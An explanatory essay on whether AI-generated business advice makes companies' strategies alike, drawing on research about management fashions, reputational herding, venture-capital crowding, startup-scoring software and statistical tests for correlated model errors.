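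Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. One estimate put adoption among Fortune 500 companies at 90%. By 1987, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them had abandoned them. Articles about quality circles multiplied until 1983 and were back to their earlier level by 1986.

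Abrahamson notes that a technique might also rise and fall in popularity because a regulator requires it and later drops the rule, or because the problem it solves goes away. He also thinks that managers adopt fashions partly because they have real problems to solve. American manufacturers in the early 1980s all faced strong competition from Japan, so many had a reason to work on quality at the same time. It is less clear why companies with such different products and workforces would all need the same kind of meeting.

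One of the seven choices in the trendslop experiment was between centralisation and decentralisation, and the models leaned towards decentralisation. Abrahamson cites the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who compared companies' swings between the two to the movement of women's hemlines. If Mintzberg was right, a model trained only on business writing from a more centralising period might lean the other way.

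### Consultants as carriers

Abrahamson calls consultancies, management gurus, business publications and business schools "fashion setters." In his account, they compete to notice what managers are beginning to want, describe a technique in words that make it sound like progress, and offer it first. A consultancy is well placed for this because it hears the same complaints from many clients. Preference tuning has a similar weakness because it also rewards advice that people already find appealing.

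There is less direct evidence that consultants carry particular practices from one client to the next. Abrahamson tracked their interest in quality circles by measuring the thickness of the yearly conference proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, a body of consultants and practitioners. The volumes grew thicker and then thinner, much as the number of articles rose and fell. Consultants were discussing quality circles most when companies were adopting them, but they may have been following their clients' interest. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that hired the same consultancy with similar companies that hired none, and check whether the clients grew more alike after the consultants arrived.

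Consultants can produce varied ideas when the task calls for them, as the BCG consultants did when they invented shoes without AI. But they were designing a product, not advising a client who expected to hear the latest thinking.

### What companies gain from following a fashion

Staw and Epstein tested whether fashionable techniques made companies more profitable. They counted newspaper and magazine articles that linked 100 of the largest American industrial companies with three popular ideas of the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and employee "empowerment". They adjusted each company's count for its size, because large companies get more coverage. They also used interviews by Easton and Jarrell, who had identified 36 of the 100 as serious users of total quality management, a company-wide programme for improving quality.

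| Outcome | Result for companies linked to popular techniques |
|---|---|
| Profitability | No improvement over three to five years |
| Admiration among executives and financial analysts | Higher |
| Ratings for innovation and quality of management | Higher |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus | Higher |
| Chief executive's long-term pay, such as stock options | No clear difference |

Total quality management was associated with a substantial gain in reputation between 1991 and 1995. Companies' ratings in Fortune magazine's survey of admired companies rose by about 0.35 points, after Staw and Epstein allowed for size, profitability and earlier reputation, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Ratings averaged 6.67, with a standard deviation of 0.88. By their estimates, a company would have needed profitability about one and a half standard deviations higher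 to gain 0.35 points.

Press coverage predicted a better reputation even after Staw and Epstein accounted for which companies had actually adopted total quality management. Being known for a technique seems to have helped companies separately from any effect of using it. Companies that joined a popular trend were also rated more innovative.

None of these findings came from an experiment, so a company with a skilled publicity department might get both more articles about its work teams and more admiration, and the researchers' adjustments would not remove that effect. Flat profits don't prove that the techniques were useless, because customers gain when every manufacturer reduces its defects. Profits also still mattered for reputation. IBM had the highest rating in Fortune's survey from 1983 to 1986, fell to 354th in 1994 after two years of losses, and was 37th in 1999.

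MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports a similar pattern for computing. It covers 109 companies and eight fashionable innovations, including e-commerce, data warehouses and business process reengineering. Companies that the press mentioned more often alongside an innovation that was gaining popularity had higher reputation scores the following year. Companies still use e-commerce and data warehouses, so an idea can be both fashionable and useful.

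These studies cover management practices and information technology, and the choice of a market position may work differently. But they suggest why a manager might be content with generic advice from a model. If boards and analysts reward managers for sounding up to date, presenting a fashionable recommendation can help a manager even when it doesn't help the company.

### Failing together and failing alone

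Managers may also copy others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers with this concern can have good reason to imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. Unlike someone in an information cascade, such a manager may copy an investment he expects to lose money.

Suppose Clara and David run grocery chains in different regions and are each considering opening small city-centre stores. The stores will earn each chain $10 million if the idea is good and lose it $15 million if the idea is bad, and at first the two are equally likely. Half of all managers are skilled, and their evidence is right 80% of the time, while the other half's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the managers themselves. Skilled managers all notice the same things, so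 their evidence always agrees.

Clara decides first. Her evidence is favourable, and evidence from a manager of unknown skill is right 65% of the time, so she can expect to earn

0.65 × $10 million − 0.35 × $15 million = $1.25 million

She opens the stores. David's evidence is unfavourable and cancels hers, so the chances are even again and he faces an expected loss of $2.5 million. His owners would want him to stay out.

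Owners of other companies, who might hire David one day, will judge his skill once everyone knows how the stores turned out. The table shows the probability they would give that he is skilled if they assume that each manager acted on his or her own evidence.

| David's decision | He turns out to be right | He turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Clara's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to Clara's | 53% | 13% |

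Two skilled managers would have agreed, so any disagreement means that at least one of them lacks skill. If David alone is wrong, he is the one who most likely lacks it. If he and Clara are both wrong, they may both be skilled and have had the same bad luck, so his reputation barely suffers.

Either choice is equally likely to be right, so David can expect a rating of about 56% if he follows Clara and 33% if he doesn't. He therefore follows her and opens the stores. If people work out that he would have done so whatever his evidence, they will learn nothing from his decision and his rating will stay at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

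Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required skilled managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their article, showed that it usually doesn't. If skilled managers' mistakes are unrelated, David's rating depends only on whether he is right. It is 62% if he is and 29% if he isn't. If the stores are equally likely to succeed or fail, he has no reason to prefer either decision. But if everyone had first given the stores a 55% chance of success, Clara's and David's evidence would cancel out and the chance would stay at 55%, so David would be more likely to be right if he invested. His expected rating would be 47% if he invested and 43% if he didn't, although the company could still expect to lose $1.25 million on the investment.

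Real examples of reputational herding are hard to identify. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention research showing that security analysts tend to make similar forecasting errors, as reputational herding would predict. But an unexpected recession would also make all the analysts wrong in the same direction, without any copying. To distinguish herding from other causes, a researcher would need to know what each manager privately believed before hearing about the others, and companies rarely record this.

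The finance professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's trading experiment rarely herded, but unlike David, they had nobody to impress. An executive with people to impress might find protection like David's in a strategy that every leading model recommends.

### How much chief executives differ

If executives all thought alike because of shared training and fear for their reputations, graduates of the same business school who run companies in the same sector should be among the most alike. For *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (2020), Yang, Christensen and colleagues interviewed 262 Harvard Business School alumni who led manufacturing companies in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most were chief executives. Two people scored each interview on 14 practices, such as whether the company looked for alternatives before deciding and later checked the results against its original assumptions. Scores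 ran from 1, for executives who relied on instinct and reacted to events, to 5, for companies that planned ahead and used evidence.

Executives' average scores ranged from 1.56 to 3.89. In a bell curve with 262 scores, the highest and lowest are usually five to six standard deviations apart, so about two thirds of the executives probably scored within 0.4 points of the overall average. Averaging 14 scores hides some of the variety, though, because a company that was highly systematic about one practice could be casual about another. Scores on each of the 14 practices ranged from 1 to 5.

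A company's industry explained almost none of these differences, even when the researchers divided the companies into 132 narrow categories. Executives in similar industries therefore differed a good deal from one another, whereas the models in the trendslop experiment gave similar advice to different companies. Neither result shows much adjustment to a company's circumstances, although larger companies did tend to be more systematic.

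The interviews measured how executives made decisions, which may vary more than the decisions themselves. Two chief executives might both choose differentiation, one after six months of analysis and the other with almost none. Yang and colleagues also recorded what kind of competitive advantage each company pursued, and sorted recent strategic decisions into 17 types, such as acquisitions and expansion into new regions. These records could show how often experienced executives favour a distinctive product over low costs, and whether the choice depends on the market.

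Individual executives do seem to affect how their companies perform. Yang and colleagues cite Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), a study of managers' effects on company policies, to support the view that chief executives' strategic decisions shape results. The published version of their own study, *How Do Chief Executive Officers Make Strategy?* (2025), found that companies with more systematic methods grew faster and were more profitable, apparently because they appointed chief executives with that style. If every company were only following its peers, a change of chief executive should matter less.

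Yang warned against looking for a recipe in the histories of successful companies. If the causes of success were obvious, he said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *The secret behind successful CEOs* (2026), "everyone would follow them and the competitive advantage would disappear".

### A course that lasted 35 years

The same interviews contain some of the best evidence that a shared source can make executives more alike. Until the early 1980s, Harvard's required strategy course taught students to think like general managers and avoided standard frameworks. Michael Porter took over the course in 1983 and rebuilt it around the analysis of competition. Students who arrived just before and just after the change otherwise differed little, so the researchers could treat the change almost as an experiment.

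More than three decades later, executives who had taken Porter's version made more deliberate choices about which markets to serve and how to win in them. They also seemed less systematic about putting strategies into practice, which his course covered less, though this result depended on the statistical method. The study included only 185 MBA graduates in total, and far fewer from the years around 1983, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

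The course is a clear case of DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. One professor's framework gave the same habit to people who later ran unrelated companies and who probably did not think they were imitating anyone. But Harvard's graduates still varied widely in their methods, with nothing like the 95% agreement that some models show when asked to name a tree.

### Spending on AI

Large technology companies invested heavily in AI data centres in 2025 and 2026, and companies in other industries raised their AI budgets. In Oliver Wyman Forum's survey, 80% of CFOs called AI a top priority for transforming finance departments and 89% were increasing investment in at least one use of AI in finance, but only 8% were using it at scale. Oliver Wyman is a consultancy, so it is one of the fashion setters Abrahamson describes.

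*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) describes how herding could produce a boom of this kind. In its economic model, a new technology of unknown quality arrives. Rational investors each have some private information about it and can also see how much others invest. If the early information is too optimistic, investment is high, and investors take this as further evidence that the technology is good. A technology that turns out to be unproductive then produces a boom followed by a bust.

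AI fits parts of this description. Companies learn about their rivals' spending long before anyone knows the returns. Fortune (2026) reports on surveys of nearly 750 executives, whose companies reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% from AI in 2025. The gains were much smaller in every major industry when researchers calculated them from revenue and employment. John Graham, who co-wrote both this study and the one with simulated CFOs, said that finance chiefs may be optimistic about AI's potential. A chief executive who wrongly stayed out of AI would also be wrong alone, like David in the bottom right of the table.

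An equally straightforward explanation is that companies weighed the evidence separately, without herding, and all decided to invest, as five advisers might all find good reasons for a grocer to avoid a price war. Every company can see that AI systems have become much more capable, and cloud providers can also see how much computing power their customers are asking for. The small gains in revenue are only weak evidence against investing, because few companies use AI at scale yet and Graham also expects some delay before the benefits appear.

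Competition could produce the same spending even if companies neither copy one another nor agree about the technology. A cloud provider that doubts the most optimistic forecasts may still build data centres because its customers would otherwise move to a rival with spare capacity. It would be responding to its rivals without ignoring its own information.

The most useful evidence is inside the companies. A provider knows how much of its AI capacity customers are using and what its own staff forecast before rivals announced their plans. If providers with idle data centres cut back while those with full ones kept building, they would be acting on their own evidence. If those with idle capacity raised their budgets whenever a rival did, herding would be a more likely explanation, though they might also be trying to keep rivals from taking future customers. Board minutes could help to distinguish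 these explanations, since directors who feared losing customers would probably have asked how many the company stood to lose.

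## Venture investors: crowding, data tools and disagreement

Venture investors buy stakes in young companies, most of which have little revenue and no track record. They invest for pension funds, university endowments and other backers who can take their money elsewhere, so they share some of executives' reasons for protecting their reputations by following others. But they leave better evidence than executives do, because researchers can see which companies each investor chose and what became of them.

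### A few successes pay for the rest

A venture fund profits when another company buys one of its startups at a high price, or when the startup sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Most startups reach neither outcome. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites research in which about half of venture-backed startups returned nothing to their investors, and other research in which 10% of investments produced 85% of the returns.

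In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google. By 2005 its stake was worth $4 billion, so Sequoia could have lost $12.5 million on each of 300 other startups and still made a profit. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, had a friend who rented her garage to Google's founders, but he reportedly didn't want to meet them. Missing out on Google cost Bessemer far more than a failed investment would have.

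Profits are also very uneven among investors. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, collected data on more than 100,000 people who had worked at American venture firms. The most successful 1% of investors, about 120 people, made about 57% of all net profits, and the top 5% made about 90%. Some of them were probably lucky, but investors with five earlier successes were more likely to succeed with their next investment.

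When so much depends on a few companies, investors lose a lot by sharing a blind spot. Suppose ten investors look at a strange but excellent startup, and each has a 20% chance of seeing its potential. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten rely on the same judgement, the chance is 20%. Google could do without Bessemer's money because Sequoia judged the company differently and invested.

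### Why investors need others to agree

One investor who believes in a startup can get it started but often can't afford to fund it until it's built. As strategy+business' *The Impact of Financing Risk on Innovative Startups* explains, investors often fund startups in stages so they can stop if early results are bad. Later stages usually cost more and need new investors, who have to be convinced too.

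In separate work, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors turn away from the most innovative startups when they fear that later funding will be scarce. Suppose two startups each need $2 million for a first test and $10 million to finish the product if the test succeeds. One is building a robot that stocks supermarket shelves, and the other is building an ordinary delivery app.

| | Shelf robot | Delivery app |
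|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test succeeds | 20% | 80% |
| Value of the company if it finishes the product | $50 million | $16 million |
| Expected profit if investors pay in stages | $6 million | $2.8 million |
| Expected profit if they pay all $12 million at the start | −$2 million | $0.8 million |

With staged payments, the robot is the better investment. But investors who doubt that anyone will provide the $10 million later may try to protect the startup by giving it all the money at once. They then lose the chance to stop after a failed test. This matters much more for the robot, which will probably fail its test, so they fund the app instead.

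An investor who avoids the robot because others dislike it may not be ignoring good evidence, because other investors' opinions affect whether the company survives. A startup may succeed partly because everyone likes it. Agreement among investors is therefore harder to interpret than agreement on the answer to an arithmetic problem.

### Preferences that investors share

Investors have few hard facts about a new company, and many say they rely on gut feeling and "pattern matching", or likeness to companies they already know. This can tilt their choices towards certain kinds of company even if they don't copy one another. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French administrative data to build a model that predicts how well new companies will do. They found that investors favoured male founders, graduates of elite schools and companies based in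 Paris. Companies with these traits did succeed more often, but investors exaggerated how much the traits mattered. They backed some companies that the model predicted would do badly and passed over others that it predicted would do well.

The investors' preference was correct on average, but they applied it too strongly. Preference tuning may similarly make a language model almost always choose an option it had only mildly favored. Here, however, the prediction tool revealed how narrow the human choices were. A fund that used such a model might have backed a wider range of founders.

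Investors also appear to have crowded into the same kinds of business. Carniel, Gastaud and Dalle (2019), in *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space*, analysed 110,000 funding rounds for American startups between 2000 and 2017. Over about a decade, early investments became markedly more concentrated and moved towards less technical fields. The change coincided with the growth of accelerators, programmes that invest small sums in groups of young companies and train their founders. More recently, investment had begun to move away from those fields.

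A rise in concentration doesn't show that investors copied one another. Amazon began renting out computing power during this period, which made software and web companies much cheaper to start. If there were more promising software startups, investors would have backed more of them even without speaking to each other.

### Startups from busy markets

If investors in a boom merely follow the crowd, the companies they choose should be worse. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this with 12,285 American startups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. For each startup, they counted how many others received their first funding in the same quarter, then followed the companies until 2010.

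Startups from busy quarters failed more often. The estimated chance of bankruptcy was 20% for startups from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) and 35% for those from a fairly busy one (the 75th percentile). But among companies that went public, those from the busier quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day of the IPO. They also had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in busy markets take bigger risks rather than simply choosing worse companies.

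This doesn't show that the risks paid off. The extra $54 million is about 17% of the average IPO value implied by their estimates. The gain would disappear if the chance of going public fell from 13% to 11%, and startups from quiet markets were in fact more likely to go public. Investors may also have paid higher prices for their stakes when money was plentiful.

The link between busy markets and more valuable successes came mainly from investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years. Less experienced investors also had more failures in busy markets, but their successes were not clearly more valuable. The idea that herding is wasteful may therefore be roughly right for less experienced investors, but not for experienced ones.

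New technologies might both attract money and be risky, which could explain why startups funded in busy markets are riskier even if the extra money has no effect of its own. To test whether it does, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good period for buyout funds also tends to bring money to venture funds, whether or not there are better startups to fund. When the researchers looked only at increases in venture investment predicted by earlier buyout fundraising, the effects were larger. This suggests that plentiful money itself encouraged investors to take risks, assuming that whatever helped the buyout funds did not also make startups riskier two years later.

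The study counted the startups that received money but didn't measure how similar they were. Three hundred companies funded in one quarter could include 200 food-delivery apps, or they could all be different. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot times investors fund everything they would have funded before, as well as more radical projects. If so, a boom can increase variety even though investors are all investing at once.

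These experiments hurt some employees' careers. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) found that startup jobs created in hotter markets ended sooner. Scientists, engineers and other technical workers who joined startups during booms were also promoted more slowly over the next two to five years, while managers and business staff were less affected.

### Venture money and AI companies

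AI companies took a very large share of venture money in 2025 and 2026, much of it in a few enormous rounds for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Measuring that share in dollars can make investors look more alike than they are. Suppose 100 startups raise money and ten are AI companies. If one AI company raises $2 billion and the other 99 startups raise $10 million each, AI accounts for 70% of the money but 10% of the companies, and most investors may have backed companies outside AI.

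The label also covers very different businesses. A chip designer, a drug discovery company and a contract-drafting service may all count as AI companies, although they have different customers and could fail for different reasons.

Even a high share of deals going to AI startups could, like companies' spending on data centres, result from either herding or shared evidence. Investors may be following respected firms, or each may have decided alone after seeing AI systems improve and their sales grow. Financing risk is a third possible explanation. An investor with private doubts may still choose an AI startup because it will raise later funding more easily than an equally good company in an unfashionable field.

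Investors' private notes would be better evidence of whether they follow one another than a wave of bankruptcies would, since Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that more failures can accompany bigger successes. If the notes show that investors' own tests of a product went badly, but they invested anyway after a famous firm joined, they were probably following that firm, although they might have been counting on it to pay for the next round.

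### Software that scores startups

Over roughly the past decade, dozens of venture firms have built software that tracks startups and scores their prospects based on patterns in the records of earlier startups. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied how firms' investments changed after they adopted such tools.

Venture firms don't usually announce when they start using a scoring system, so researchers infer the date from the firms' hiring. A firm that hires its first data scientist has probably begun to use data in new ways, though the hiring date is only an approximate guide and the new employee may do other work.

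In the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli explains that he also measured how much a startup resembled earlier ones by comparing the text of its business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry. He calls the result "backward-similarity". A grocery-delivery app, for example, would score high if investors had already funded a dozen others.

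Venture firms that adopted data tools got better at choosing startups that would survive and raise more money, but only among startups similar to earlier ones. They also shifted their investments towards such startups, and became less likely to fund companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

This tradeoff could hurt a venture fund's returns. In a hypothetical example, a fund invests $1 million in each of 100 startups. Without the software, 40 of them return $2 million each and two return $50 million each, for a total of $180 million. With it, 50 return $2 million each but only one returns $50 million, so the total falls to $150 million even though more companies succeed. The real effect depends on how many breakthroughs a firm loses.

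The improvement in later fundraising may also be less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on other investors liking the company. If they use similar software, a high score could predict later funding simply because their software is likely to score the company highly too, even if the company is no better than those with lower scores.

Firms that adopt data tools may differ from other firms in many ways, so Bonelli studied a change that pushed some firms towards adoption, the arrival of Amazon's cheap computing services. These services led to many more startups in some industries, so investors who specialised in those industries had more companies to sift through and more reason to automate the work. The results suggested that the tools caused the change in investments. The method works only if cheap computing affected these investors' choices mainly through automation. That condition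 is hard to meet, because cheap computing also changed which startups they could choose from.

This study is the closest evidence from real markets that a prediction tool narrows investors' choices. It followed investors who were spending real money and tracked the results of their decisions. The consultants who used GPT-4 to invent shoes were in an experiment, and no money was at stake in the models' Kickstarter forecasts.

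Scoring tools, however, learn from how earlier startups turned out, while language models learn largely from what people have written, including praise for strategies that nobody checked. A scoring tool also ranks companies that already exist and can't tell a founder to differentiate. Many venture firms built their own systems, so their mistakes may be less alike than those of firms that all ask ChatGPT. Bonelli measured whether investments resembled the past, not whether different investors' choices resembled one another. Two firms could both become more backward-looking while one invested in delivery apps and the other in payroll software.

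Data tools might also widen an investor's search. *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists*, a post published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), examines whether such tools help venture firms invest outside their usual networks. They can track thousands of startups through signs such as hiring and website traffic, so an investor may not need an introduction from a friend.

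A wider search would not necessarily find more unusual companies. A tool might help an investor discover a founder in a town she has never visited, but the founder's company could be much like a dozen others.

Founders might also respond to the tools. Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, asks whether entrepreneurs will start more companies that resemble past ones if those are easier to fund. If they do, startups would become more alike even before investors choose among them.

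### Felin's argument from disagreement

Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, thinks Bonelli's results reveal a general problem. In his contribution to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, he argues that a system trained on many past cases learns what usually works, whereas a strategy creates value when someone sees an opportunity that others don't. If everyone agrees that a site is perfect for a grocery store, the landlord will charge a high rent, but a grocer who alone knows why an ugly site would work can rent it cheaply.

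Felin also doubts that AI can produce anything truly new, but the argument from disagreement doesn't depend on that. Even excellent new ideas from a model would be worth less to each company if every company got them.

Felin cites research by Luca Gius to support his view, but he overstates Gius's finding when he says that disagreement among judges is among "the best predictors of startup success".

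### What judges' disagreement predicts

In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2024) used records from 67 competitions in which judges scored startups from 1 to 7. The data covered 2,650 startups and 1,054 judges, about a third of whom had founded a company. At least three judges scored each startup separately.

He measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the judges' scores. Suppose one startup receives five 5s, and another receives 7, 7, 6, 3 and 2. Both average 5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and about 2.3 for the second. Judges disagreed a great deal. Differences between judges scoring the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between startups accounted for the other 38%.

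Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges more went on to do better. But the average score was usually a stronger predictor than disagreement. The table compares the two, using the study's estimates and the typical spread of each measure.

| Outcome by 2023 | One standard deviation more disagreement | One standard deviation higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence ranking on Crunchbase, a startup database | +2 percentiles | +10 percentiles |
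| Chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue | +5 points | +9 points |
| Estimated chance of a successful sale or IPO | +4 points | +14 points |

The average score also predicted total funding better, except among startups that had raised no money before the competition. An investor who can use only one number should therefore usually choose the judges' average score, though their disagreement is useful as a second number.

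Gius used an embedding model to compare each startup's description with all the others. Disagreement predicted revenue, prominence and a successful exit only among the more distinctive half of startups, where it predicted revenue about as well as the average score did. Being distinctive was no advantage by itself. By the study's estimates, a distinctive startup with an average amount of disagreement had a slightly lower chance of a successful exit than a conventional one with the same scores.

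Unlike startups from busy markets, divisive startups didn't fail more often. Gius considered whether disagreement was merely a sign of risk, but more failures would be expected if it were.

Some of the disagreement seems to have come from misunderstandings that better explanations removed. It fell by about 20% between the first and last rounds of a competition, after startups had been able to rewrite their applications. It fell by the same amount when a new set of judges scored the last round, so the judges had not simply persuaded one another. A panel may therefore disagree about a startup because its plan is brilliant or because its application is unclear.

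The outcome measures are imperfect too. Only 10% of the startups with data had been bought, so the chance of a successful exit was mostly a forecast by PitchBook, a data company. Gius could match 40% of the startups to Crunchbase and 28% to PitchBook, and those that vanished early are probably less likely to appear in either. None of the outcomes measures how much an investor would have earned.

Divisive startups raised more funding, however, even when their ideas were ordinary. Gius suggests this is because many venture firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an early investment. This "champion" rule would have helped a firm whose partners disagreed about Airbnb, which many investors thought absurd. But it also lets through ordinary ideas that one partner has misunderstood. Gius recommends taking disagreement seriously only when the idea is unusual.

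### Being right before others agree

Felin's argument explains why a startup that everyone already wants may be a poor bargain. That doesn't mean investors should look for startups that most people dislike, because most people may be right. Much of the disagreement among the three investors in the Kickstarter tournament was probably noise.

A correct consensus can also be profitable for whoever acts on it first. If ten investors would all love a startup but only one has met the founder, that investor can buy a stake before the others bid up the price, even though they would all share the same opinion of it.

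Some investors also get better access to deals than others. Jackson and Strebulaev compared investors who barely made the Midas List, Forbes magazine's yearly ranking of 100 leading venture investors, with investors who barely missed it. Over the next few years, those who made the list had about 10% more success, mainly through new investments in companies that later went public or reached high valuations. Their existing investments did no better, so Jackson and Strebulaev think that fame got them into better deals. However, the extra successes did not come from companies that sold for an unusually high multiple of the money invested. This is what we would expect from Felin's argument if the famous investors were buying into companies that others also wanted, and so had to pay higher prices.

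A venture investor usually needs other investors to disagree with her about a company when she invests and to agree with her later. If she buys a tenth of a company when others value it at $10 million, she profits once they value it at $100 million. If they never change their minds, the company may run out of money before it can prove them wrong. A prediction tool trained on past startups could help her estimate which companies other investors will want to fund. It would be less help in finding companies they undervalue if they all had the same estimate.

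## How to tell homogenisation from genuine agreement

The owners of a regional grocer may have five memos that all recommend differentiation and no results to check them against, whereas a venture investor eventually finds out which startups succeeded. Six tests can help the owners judge how much to trust that agreement. Researchers have used versions of these tests on language models, mostly on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions. Each test misses something, so a group of advisers can pass one and fail another.

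### Change the facts

The owners can describe the grocer to an adviser twice, first as it is and then as if it had the lowest costs in the region, and see whether the recommendation changes.

The value of a recommendation depends on how often the adviser gives it when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser says "differentiate" in 95% of cases where that is right and in 90% of cases where low prices would be better. If the owners start out thinking that the two strategies are equally likely to be right, the advice should raise their belief in differentiation to only

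(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 51%

If the adviser said "differentiate" in only 20% of the cases where it was wrong, the same recommendation would raise their belief to 83%.

To run this test, somebody has to know that the right answer has changed. It is easy to invent a case with extreme costs where this is clear, but an adviser who passes may still fail on a real company with ambiguous accounts.

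Contradictions can expose some mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The grocer's owners could run the same test by asking two models whether refitting the stores would earn more than cutting prices, then asking in a fresh conversation whether cutting prices would earn more than refitting.

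This method misses advisers who are consistently wrong. A model with a firm preference for differentiation would endorse the refit and reject the price cut without contradicting itself. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in writing, depending on the set of questions.

### Why short descriptions exaggerate sameness

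A weak preference can decide every answer when an adviser has no other basis for choosing. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a skincare product from a list of ten. One came from a well-known brand such as CeraVe, and the other nine came from invented brands. When all ten products had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models chose the known brand in all 670 trials.

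The models' preference for known brands mostly disappeared when the products differed in quality. When an invented brand's product was clearly better, the models chose the known brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. Even when the invented brand's rating was just a tenth of a star higher, the models chose it 64% of the time, though Claude switched to it in only 22% of those cases.

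Asking a model whether a nameless company should differentiate is like asking it to choose among identical creams. A model that always recommends differentiation might still recommend low prices if given the company's accounts, so very short prompts can make models look more uniform than they are in use. But short prompts can't fully explain trendslop, because Romasanta and colleagues also tried detailed company descriptions, which changed the answers by only 11% on average. Strategy is also harder than comparing ratings, because anyone can see that 4.6 stars beats 4.5, but a model has to work out what a grocer's supplier costs imply.

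A change of answer doesn't prove good judgement either. When Chu and Hou kept the products identical but added authoritative language to one invented brand's description, such as a made-up clinical trial, that brand won 73% of the time. The models were responding to apparent evidence that they had no way to check. A chief executive who describes a mediocre butcher as "award-winning" might sway a model's advice in the same way.

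### Change what should not matter

Reordering the options, or rewording the question without changing its meaning, should not affect the recommendation. The 19% effect of option order in the trendslop experiment was therefore a warning sign. In the skincare study, a product's place in the list explained 6.5% of the variation in the models' rankings, while its brand explained 1.2%.

Sensitivity to order can also create false agreement. Suppose two advisers know nothing about grocers and each pick the first option 80% of the time. If both see "differentiate" first, they agree in

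0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. If they see the options in opposite orders, they agree in only 32%. Choosing the order at random, separately for each adviser, brings the average to 50%, which is what two coin tosses would give.

An adviser who recommends differentiation to everyone passes this test, so the owners should also change the facts and see whether the advice changes. When they swap labels, they should use only ones that mean the same thing, unlike "commoditisation" and "cost leadership".

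Answers that stay the same when the prompt changes may still be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Rewording the prompt and reversing the order of the labels barely affected how much the models' mistakes overlapped. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the overlap slightly.

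### Correct for chance

Two advisers who both like differentiation will often agree even if neither has read the accounts. If each recommends it 90% of the time, they will both say "differentiate" in 81% of cases and both say "low prices" in 1%, so they will agree in 82% of cases by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeds that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

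If two advisers would agree in 82% of cases by chance and they agree in 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two advisers who paid no attention to the cases would therefore agree almost as often.

Kappa can also make good advisers look worse when most cases have the same correct answer. Suppose two advisers are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If half of all grocers should differentiate, their kappa is 0.81. If 90% should, it falls to about 0.61.

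Advisers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared how three models and human raters diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. The models' kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

### Look at shared mistakes

Good advisers should agree when they are right, so shared mistakes are a better sign of homogenisation than overall agreement. A simulated job market in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows why overall agreement is hard to interpret. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. But 20 firms with perfect judgement would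 all have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75%.

Kim and colleagues therefore also examined wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

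A majority vote among models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

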